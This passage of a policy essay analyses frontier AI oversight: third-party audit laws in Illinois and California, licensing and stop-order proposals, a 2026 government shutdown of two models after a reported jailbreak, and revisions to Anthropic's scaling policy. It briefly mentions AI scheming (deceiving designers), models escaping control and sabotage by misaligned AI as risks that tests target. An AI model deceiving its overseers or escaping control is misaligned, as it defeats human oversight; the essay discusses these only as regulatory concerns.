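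California's register is better suited to catching misconduct than leniency. Anyone can report a registered auditor, and the auditor may not retaliate against employees who report it. But an auditor who sincerely interprets a vague promise generously hasn't necessarily broken any rule. Publishing the audit reports is more likely to expose leniency, because readers could notice that one firm never finds a material deviation. Illinois requires publication, but California's AB 1405 only requires the auditor to give the report to the client.

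### What auditors can see, and who can do the work

An auditor in Illinois is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. But Larkfield can require auditors to read everything on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. It has a legitimate reason for these limits, since a document that explains how to get around X would be very useful to a hacker. Still, an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare this month's test results with last month's.

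The act refers to "materials" and does not expressly let auditors test the model or question staff. Materials may be enough to check compliance, since records can show whether a required measure was in place, but assessing safety requires access to the model itself. Anthropic's proposal would therefore give evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions.

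AB 1405 partly remedies poor access with a simple requirement that the auditor's report state its limitations, including any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. If Larkfield refused to hand over a test log, its auditor would have to mention the gap, and anyone who obtained the report could take it into account.

It is also unclear who would do the audits. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other business groups called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter about AB 1405 that the Assembly committee quotes. When the Illinois bill passed, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculated that the industry would have about a year and a half to build the expertise the law requires.

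That seems feasible for compliance audits. Accounting firms already know how to check records, test internal controls and document their findings. AB 1405 makes it easy for them to enter the field, because licensed accountants can satisfy its independence rules by following those of their own profession. They would need technical help, and Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

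Safety assessments are a bigger problem, because few people know how to draw out a frontier model's dangerous abilities, and many of them have worked for the developers. California's 12-month rule would exclude some of the people best able to find what Larkfield had missed, because they used to work for the company. A longer ban would make auditors more independent but leave fewer competent ones. Until more people can do this work, legislators have a practical reason to start with compliance audits, as Illinois did.

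### Support and opposition in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law and both California bills, even though they are among the companies that would have to open their records. But auditors in Illinois check a company against promises it wrote itself, so a careful developer has little to fear from an audit there.

In 2024 Anthropic expected some form of third-party testing to eventually become a legal requirement, but thought governments and companies should experiment first. In June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that doesn't meet high safety standards. If officials set those standards, the law would replace company frameworks for the most important decision,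 which is whether to release a model.

OpenAI would prefer that federal law require assessments. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane calls for mandatory national rules and says OpenAI will support state laws until Congress acts. Federal rules could set uniform standards for assessors' qualifications and their access to highly sensitive information. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require audits nationally and override some state audit rules, but it hasn't advanced.

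The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, supported both California bills because the United States has no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI. It particularly liked the commission, which could have updated safety standards without new legislation. The final law left the commission out.

The business groups were less enthusiastic. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that a seven-person commission could judge AI in fields as different as health care and finance. TechNet pointed to separate schemes in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that a developer might face conflicting versions of best practice. BSA, the software trade group, said California should build on national and international standards instead of creating its own regime. The signed version of SB 813 partly addresses these objections by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards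 where practicable and to accept audits that companies have already undergone for similar requirements.

The complaint that legislators are moving too fast applies more strongly to Illinois, which has set a date for mandatory audits. Auditors there must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial auditing, but nobody has yet agreed on equivalent standards for frontier AI safety. However, accounting firms have little reason to hire AI experts until someone has to buy an audit, so legislators who wait for a mature profession could wait a very long time.

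Other states may soon require audits too. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Illinois developers will need auditors from January 2028, a year before California's auditor register has to open. The first auditors may therefore sign reports before any state has checked their credentials.

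## The case for government setting the safety requirements itself

An auditor in Illinois checks whether Larkfield has kept promises that Larkfield wrote itself. The government could instead write the requirements, or decide case by case whether Larkfield may launch.

Supporters of government-set safety requirements disagree about how far they should go. Dario Amodei wants an agency that can block unsafe releases, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, as Turan (2026) reports in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed a compulsory federal testing programme that might lead to licensing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

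### Who takes the risk and who bears it

Suppose an AI company called Larkfield is worth $50 billion. Launching without certain safeguards would earn it an extra $300 million but add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a cyberattack that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, which is more than Larkfield would gain. But Larkfield can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. Its directors could fully understand the danger and still find the launch profitable. This can happen whenever the possible harm is much larger than the company's value.

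Making Larkfield's own framework binding doesn't close the gap, because Larkfield has the same incentives when it decides what to promise. Heavier damages after a disaster don't help either, since a bankrupt company can't pay them. A large fine for launching without X, imposed even if nobody got hurt, would work, but somebody outside Larkfield would first have to decide that X was necessary.

Competition gives companies a reason to weaken safety requirements they set themselves. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei said Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026),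 a reposted article hostile to Amodei's proposals. The delay shows that a company can be careful despite competition, but it risks losing ground to rivals. A threshold set by government would apply to every developer in its jurisdiction, so none of them could gain an advantage by lowering it.

That reasoning applies only within the United States. Amodei therefore also proposes tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which he says would give American companies room to be careful. If the controls failed, a strict American rule could cause American developers to lose their lead without making the world much safer.

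Another argument is democratic. Larkfield's engineers may be the best people to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but they can't work out from that expertise whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is worth taking in exchange for better software or faster medical research. Most of the people exposed to the risk have no say in Larkfield's decisions. This is a strong reason for a legislature to consider the question. It is a weaker reason for any particular answer, because a legislature that knowingly left the level of risk to companies would also have made a public decision.

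### Thresholds, licences and orders to stop

The simplest method is for government to replace the company's number with its own. Amodei's November essay gives a good example involving recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. Anthropic is trying out its own rule that keeps a new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. That requirement would apply even to a developer that considered 14 days enough.

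He also wants government to be able to stop the training or use of a model if its capabilities have passed set limits and its safeguards have not kept up. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, says that either public agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the mandatory tests used to make such decisions.

A licence goes further, because a developer can't proceed until an official approves. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. To get and keep a deployment licence, a developer would have to show that it met specified safety standards and continue to meet them. That licence might come too late for a very dangerous model, which could be stolen or leaked before release. A development licence would cover this earlier period.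 The paper doesn't recommend licensing for the models of 2023, arguing that the burden could be excessive, but it says licensing may become warranted if models start to pose sufficiently severe risks to public safety.

The Trump administration considered this kind of clearance in May 2026 before it settled on voluntary testing.

Government can also let companies release models freely and keep the power to order them to stop. This differs from licensing mainly in what happens when officials do nothing. Larkfield's model would stay in the laboratory under a licensing law but go on sale under a law that only allows stop orders. The FRONTIER Act would give the federal government an emergency power of this kind.

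Anthropic has drafted a narrower version, which Politico obtained in October. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that a model could be halted only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce Department officials would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could halt it independently.

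"Imminent" is a strict standard. If Larkfield's model could teach an amateur to make a biological weapon, but nobody was known to be trying, a judge might well decide the danger wasn't imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

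### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed California's SB 53. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, if the energy secretary asked, hand over code, training data and model weights. A company that released a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

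The department would test for loss of control, weaponisation by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and scheming, which the bill defines as deceiving a system's designers or operators. It would also look for harm to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets, which makes its list broader than those in most company frameworks.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill makes release conditional on a developer taking part in the scheme and supplying information, but it sets no safety standard that a model must meet. Larkfield could receive an alarming report from the department and launch the next morning. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) misdescribes the bill as banning deployment until a model meets its safety criteria. Senator Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation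 Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), describes the scheme as a way to ensure transparency, which is closer to the text. But the bill doesn't specify when a developer has finished taking part, so an official could in practice hold up a launch by continuing to ask for documents.

The bill's larger purpose is to work out what a permanent system should look like. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan based on the test results, and then update it every year. The plan would include recommended standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no action on the bill after it was referred to a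 Senate committee on the day it was introduced.

### Moving from principles to rules

The bill rests on the assumption that government should learn before it prescribes. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) develops the same idea into a general approach. A principle states an aim, such as keeping model weights secure, and lets the developer decide how to achieve it, while a rule specifies the conduct, such as running a particular test by a set method before release. Most requirements fall somewhere between the two.

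With specific rules, a company knows exactly what it must do, and an official can easily check whether it has done it. But such rules go out of date and encourage companies to follow their wording without serving their purpose. Principles last longer and suit a regulator that knows what it wants to achieve but not how. However, companies have to guess what will satisfy the regulator, and enforcement takes more time and skill.

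Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend that governments first require developers to follow broad safety principles, have regulators closely supervise how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. Over time the requirements should probably become more specific. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. The case for a specific rule gets stronger where one of these assumptions no longer holds.

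Government can turn some requirements into specific rules sooner than others. A regulator can set a deadline for reporting the theft of model weights without a better theory of AI, and the EU's code already specifies one. Deciding where High cyber capability begins is much harder. A regulator that fixed a benchmark score today might find in six months that every new model passed it, including harmless ones. The rule would then impose pointless requirements on Larkfield, whereas a principle would still require it to install adequate safeguards.

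The early stage of this plan resembles what the EU does now, and government replaces company frameworks only later. The transition is the weak point, because a regulator with too few experts won't learn which rules to write, and companies that like the freedom of a vague duty can always say the science isn't ready. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill at least sets a deadline for the first set of recommendations, though not for Congress to act on them.

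### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026 the US government took two frontier models off the market without using any of these mechanisms. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and their report reached the government.

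At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The letter gave no reason for the restrictions, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so it shut off both models for everyone.

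The executive order of 2 June gave Lutnick no power to require a licence, and he relied on older export law. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

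Lutnick's use of both grounds was doubtful. The department had not previously treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had treated remote use of software as something other than an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the law to remote access. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the military-intelligence provision to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

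On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also rejected harmless coding requests more often. According to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the company had also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

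Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, played no visible part in any of this. The reports of Lutnick's letters don't suggest that he asked whether the company had followed it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) defends the model by pointing to its safeguards and to thousands of hours of testing by the company, the American and British governments and others, but doesn't mention the policy. Anthropic could have kept every promise in it and still lost the right to offer its product. The directive completely overrode the company's judgement without setting a published standard to replace it. When Lutnick partly relented, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place", as quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). That wording is as vague coming from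 a government as it would be in a company framework, where it would be a serious flaw.

### Whether officials know enough and can keep up

The June episode looks like good evidence for the view that officials lack the expertise to make these decisions. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. Amazon's technique had also produced code that exploited one of the flaws, but every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce such code too. If Anthropic is right, the government withdrew a product over an ability that was already widely available.

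However, these are the company's own tests, and the government's account is incomplete. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised that concern with the company.

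Supporters of licensing can reply that, with a good procedure, an agency needs less expertise than critics assume. It can require Larkfield to argue that its safeguards work and then look for flaws in that argument, without having to design the safeguards itself. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would also give officials access to much of what they can't otherwise see, though a government office holding several companies' model weights would be a very attractive target for spies.

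Speed is a harder problem. Amodei warned in June that AI could go "from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses" in the years Congress can take to act. Letting an agency update the law would help, but under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill the energy secretary can only propose a new definition of the systems the bill covers. The definition takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution, so updates could face the same delay that giving the job to an agency is supposed to avoid.

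Lutnick showed that the executive branch can act within three days of a release. But his order was so broad that it also cut off American users, about whom the government had expressed no concern. An agency with rules written in advance could act almost as fast and more precisely, because it would already have decided which jailbreaks justify which responses. A severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners might help. It scores a jailbreak on how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. Government could adopt such a scale and decide for itself which score requires a shutdown.

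### Who controls the regulator

An official who can block a model can use that power to punish a company he dislikes. The administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, four months before the directive. Lutnick gave no reasons, so outsiders had little basis for ruling out hostility as his motive. The ban doesn't prove that motive, and Amazon's report gave the government something real to look into. Hoefer worries that one-off orders like this one become precedents and gradually turn into a system of rules that nobody has debated in public.

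Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar objection to Amodei's November proposals. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, he objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would address much of this, and Anthropic asked for roughly these things. It said in June that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its draft bill adds a judge to the process, but a judge who needs a week to understand the evidence may be too slow to stop an attack already under way. A law could let officials suspend a model for a few days on their own authority and require a judge's approval after that.

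Officials can intervene even when the law doesn't set safety requirements. Lutnick already had, or claimed, enough power to close two models, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. Sam Altman called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI said such oversight "should not become the long-term default", as NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

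### Whether the rules would protect the largest companies

Le Pogam also argues that rules which only companies with large legal teams can follow let established developers write the rules and shut everyone else out. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is open to this criticism because it has no revenue test. A start-up that rented enough computing power would have the same duties as Google. The minimum fine for a full year would be $365 million, which is less than 4% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue but would bankrupt most start-ups.

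Training at this scale is so expensive that few small companies attempt it today, but a fixed computing threshold can come to cover companies well behind the frontier, as the drafters of the EU's code warned. Free government testing and fines tied to revenue would reduce the burden, but a company that has been through the process several times and knows the officials would still have an advantage.

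Anthropic's draft bill shows that incumbents are trying to write the rules. The draft mostly limits what government can do to an established company, by requiring an imminent catastrophe and a judge's approval before government can act. Lawmakers who worry about regulatory capture should therefore watch for weak rules as well as rules that keep newcomers out.

### What a company framework would still be for

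If an agency set the threshold for High cyber capability and required safeguards X, Larkfield would no longer need its own rule. It would still need a document setting out for staff who runs the tests, who can delay a launch and what to do when a result is ambiguous. Under the licensing system that Anderljung and colleagues describe, Larkfield would also have to show that it met the standards, and its framework would be an obvious place to explain how. Anthropic's draft bill would still require developers to have safety frameworks, even though it gives a court the final decision on dangerous models.

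Amodei wants companies to remain liable for negligence even when they comply with the new requirements, so a company that knew of a danger the rules didn't cover would still have a reason to address it in its framework. Regulators also need ideas for rules, and they can get some from company practice. Congress could use Anthropic's 14-day wait before self-improvement to assess the drawbacks of a pause and what researchers learn from it before deciding whether every developer should wait 60 days.

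## Whether legal force leads companies to promise less

Legislators who want to borrow ideas from company frameworks need companies to keep writing ambitious frameworks. Penalizing companies for breaking their frameworks could discourage them from doing so.

Suppose Larkfield's lawyers review its framework just before SB 53 takes effect. The framework promises safeguards X at High cyber capability, and the attorney general, or anyone who later sues for negligence, could use that promise against Larkfield if it launches without X. This gives executives a stronger reason to install X, but it also gives the lawyers a reason to change "safeguards X" to "appropriate safeguards", so that nobody can prove Larkfield broke its promise.

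Anthropic relied on the first effect when it endorsed SB 53, arguing that companies would be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks or face monetary penalties for breaking them. The second effect is strongest for precise promises because they are the easiest to prove broken. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, and adds that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of SB 53. Lawyers usually respond to this kind of uncertainty by deleting more commitments.

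In October 2024, before SB 53 became law, Anthropic published a list of its lapses from its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the deadline to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. Under SB 53, a large developer that missed such a deadline in its legally required framework could be liable for a penalty. The threat of a penalty might lead developers to take more care to test on time, but it might also lead them to stop promising deadlines or be more cautious about publishing their lapses.

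Legal force can also weaken a framework even if its wording stays the same. If a finding of High triggers an expensive duty, Larkfield's staff will be under pressure to rate the model just below High. That pressure grows with the consequences of breaking the promise.

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, which limits all of these effects. A company with revenue above $500 million won't rewrite its safety policy or delay a profitable launch just to avoid a fine of that size. Bad publicity and private lawsuits probably matter more.

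### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic dealt with the problem by keeping two documents. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to set out such a plan. In its announcement, Anthropic said it would use the new document to comply with SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

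The two documents, with the voluntary policy in its July 2026 version, compare as follows:

| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research |
| Thresholds | Tiers of capability for these risks | Four written descriptions of what a model can do or how people use it |
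| Safeguards | An approach to mitigation, protection of model weights and response to incidents | At least the existing protections against chemical and biological misuse; reports, monitoring and research projects for the other risks |
| Commitment to stop | SB 53 requires none | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Amendment | Under SB 53, publication with reasons within 30 days of a material change | Approval by the board; publication by the day the change takes effect, with a record of differences |
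| Penalty for a breach | Up to $1 million per violation | None in the policy |

Anthropic's legal document covers more risks than its voluntary policy, although a company that wanted to limit its liability would put as little as possible in the legal document. According to GovAI's commentary, version 3.0 of the voluntary policy removed radiological and nuclear risks. It also removed references to cyber operations, which the old policy had listed only as a capability under assessment. Anthropic has little choice about including these risks in the legal document, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers both cyberattacks and help with nuclear weapons.

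The law also sets a lower bar for what counts as a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. A cyberattack that killed 60 people would fall far short of Anthropic's definition but could meet California's. The law has therefore made Anthropic promise to cover a wider range of harms than it now does voluntarily.

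Anthropic's legal document seems to contain less detail than its voluntary policy. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored version 2.2 of the voluntary policy instead of the legal document because the policy was "more comprehensive". The voluntary policy is also stricter about amendments, since Anthropic must publish a new version before using it.

Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legally required document preserves the company's freedom over the voluntary one, but the state may be unable to enforce the most ambitious promises, and a customer who reads only the voluntary policy may not realise that the penalties apply to the other document. The two are also not fully separate, because Anthropic says its voluntary policy "may serve some regulatory requirements".

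### What version 3.0 changed

Two months after publishing the compliance framework, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

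According to GovAI, the first version of the old promise let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The old policy would have required Anthropic to protect the weights of sufficiently capable models from theft by state-level attackers. The new policy includes that standard only as an industry recommendation, and Anthropic itself promises to maintain its existing, weaker protections. GovAI stresses that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

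Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations involving "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until it can match them. Neither situation seems likely in a close race where one developer is careless. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy a competitor's better safeguard if it costs no more, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

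Anthropic replaced the pause pledge with two kinds of public document. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment and other work. The company grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. In its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, the company estimates the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it believes the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors would create the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

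Outside reviewers see a nearly unredacted report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may also criticise how the company treated them during the review. But Anthropic has to commission a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

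### Moving the threshold for automated research

Whether the delay promises and the compulsory review apply depends on how "highly capable" is defined. Before version 3.0, Anthropic had a lower threshold for models that could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. If a model crossed it, the company had to write an affirmative case, a document explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own aims.

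On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that this was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with one that a model would cross only if it could compress two years of AI progress into one.

Anthropic removed a threshold just as its models were approaching it, which looks bad. But it published a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold, so the public got some of the analysis that crossing it would have required.

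Anthropic has revised the definition twice since then. In the July version, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress reaches twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly, and automation is plausibly the cause. Constant progress would not count, even if Anthropic believed that progress would have slowed dramatically without AI tools. Anthropic argues that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate.

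The other changes up to July were mixed. Version 3.1 stated more clearly that Anthropic may pause when the policy doesn't require it to. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Under Version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team build a weapon far worse than COVID-19. Under the new definition, the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19. The threshold therefore now requires a more capable model but covers less destructive weapons. Version 3.4 guaranteed access to a fully unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff, but also required the company to tell the public whenever it redacts something.

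### Whether Anthropic's reasons hold up

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: tests had proved too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and the company could not meet some of the higher security requirements alone. On the last point, it cited a RAND report which found that stopping the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

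Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of such policies before joining Anthropic, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay published the same day, he gave another reason for it. Anthropic's own policy would have required it to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the pressure led to any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it.

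This is a good argument against letting a company judge its own models when it bears the full consequences of a bad result, but a weaker one for removing those consequences. Anthropic could have let an outside evaluator decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, which would have left fewer decisions to the staff who felt the pressure. The company argues, correctly, that no well-established organisations do this kind of review yet, but GovAI replies that committing to work with such organisations would help create some.

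Karnofsky also argues that a promise works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic build much better defences against jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons, which required many busy teams to cooperate. The more advanced security goals had no such effect, because nobody could see how to reach them in time. He thinks the policy worked mainly because missing a public goal would be embarrassing, and that embarrassment doesn't depend on a threat to stop training. Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks in autumn 2026, long after it had dropped the pledge, which gives his view some support.

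Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive. They think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed governments and the public in a way that a Risk Report will not. But they already doubted that Anthropic would have paused. If it wasn't going to, they would rather it drop the pledge openly and explain why than keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding.

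Some critics felt misled because Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 recommendations to Anthropic include reversing changes made in version 3.0.

The problem of acting alone explains why Anthropic dropped the pause pledge better than it explains why the replacement lacks other commitments. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have promised a minimum budget for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above some level of capability, neither of which would have made it lose the race. GovAI also points out that a company with a collective action problem should campaign hard for regulation, and Anthropic has since campaigned more. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*,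 Anthropic proposed rules that would apply directly to its own business, though the draft bill that Politico obtained in October would give courts a much narrower power.

Karnofsky doubts that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. If he is right, some of the promises companies withdraw are ones they would not have kept. The public loses little protection when that happens, and it can better predict what the company will do. It loses more when a company drops a promise it would have kept.

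### What the other developers had promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the most detailed baseline for judging whether frameworks have become weaker since the law. It scored all twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, grouped into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One criterion, for example, is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept. SaferAI adapted the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

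Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. Firm commitments generally scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
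| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best practice from each company combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

G42 came third with 24%, although SaferAI helped write its framework. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18%, NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%.

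These scores measure what companies wrote, so a company can score highly for a strong text even if it ignores it. They also don't show whether a threshold is in the right place. Since the criteria describe an ideal, a score of 34% doesn't mean Anthropic does a third of what is needed.

Even so, the gap in governance is striking, because naming an executive responsible for risk or bringing in internal auditors needs no breakthrough in the science of testing. The median score for having a dedicated risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The companies left out these easy, precise promises even when breaking them carried no special legal penalty, so vague wording in a framework written after SB 53 is poor evidence that the law caused the vagueness.

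Some promises can also weaken without any change to their text. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes Meta's thresholds, which depend on whether a model can "uniquely" enable a threat scenario. At the highest level, Critical, Meta's response is to stop development. If a competitor releases a model that can enable the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own model is no longer unique, so the promise to stop doesn't apply. SB 53's publication rule would not apply because Meta wouldn't have amended anything.

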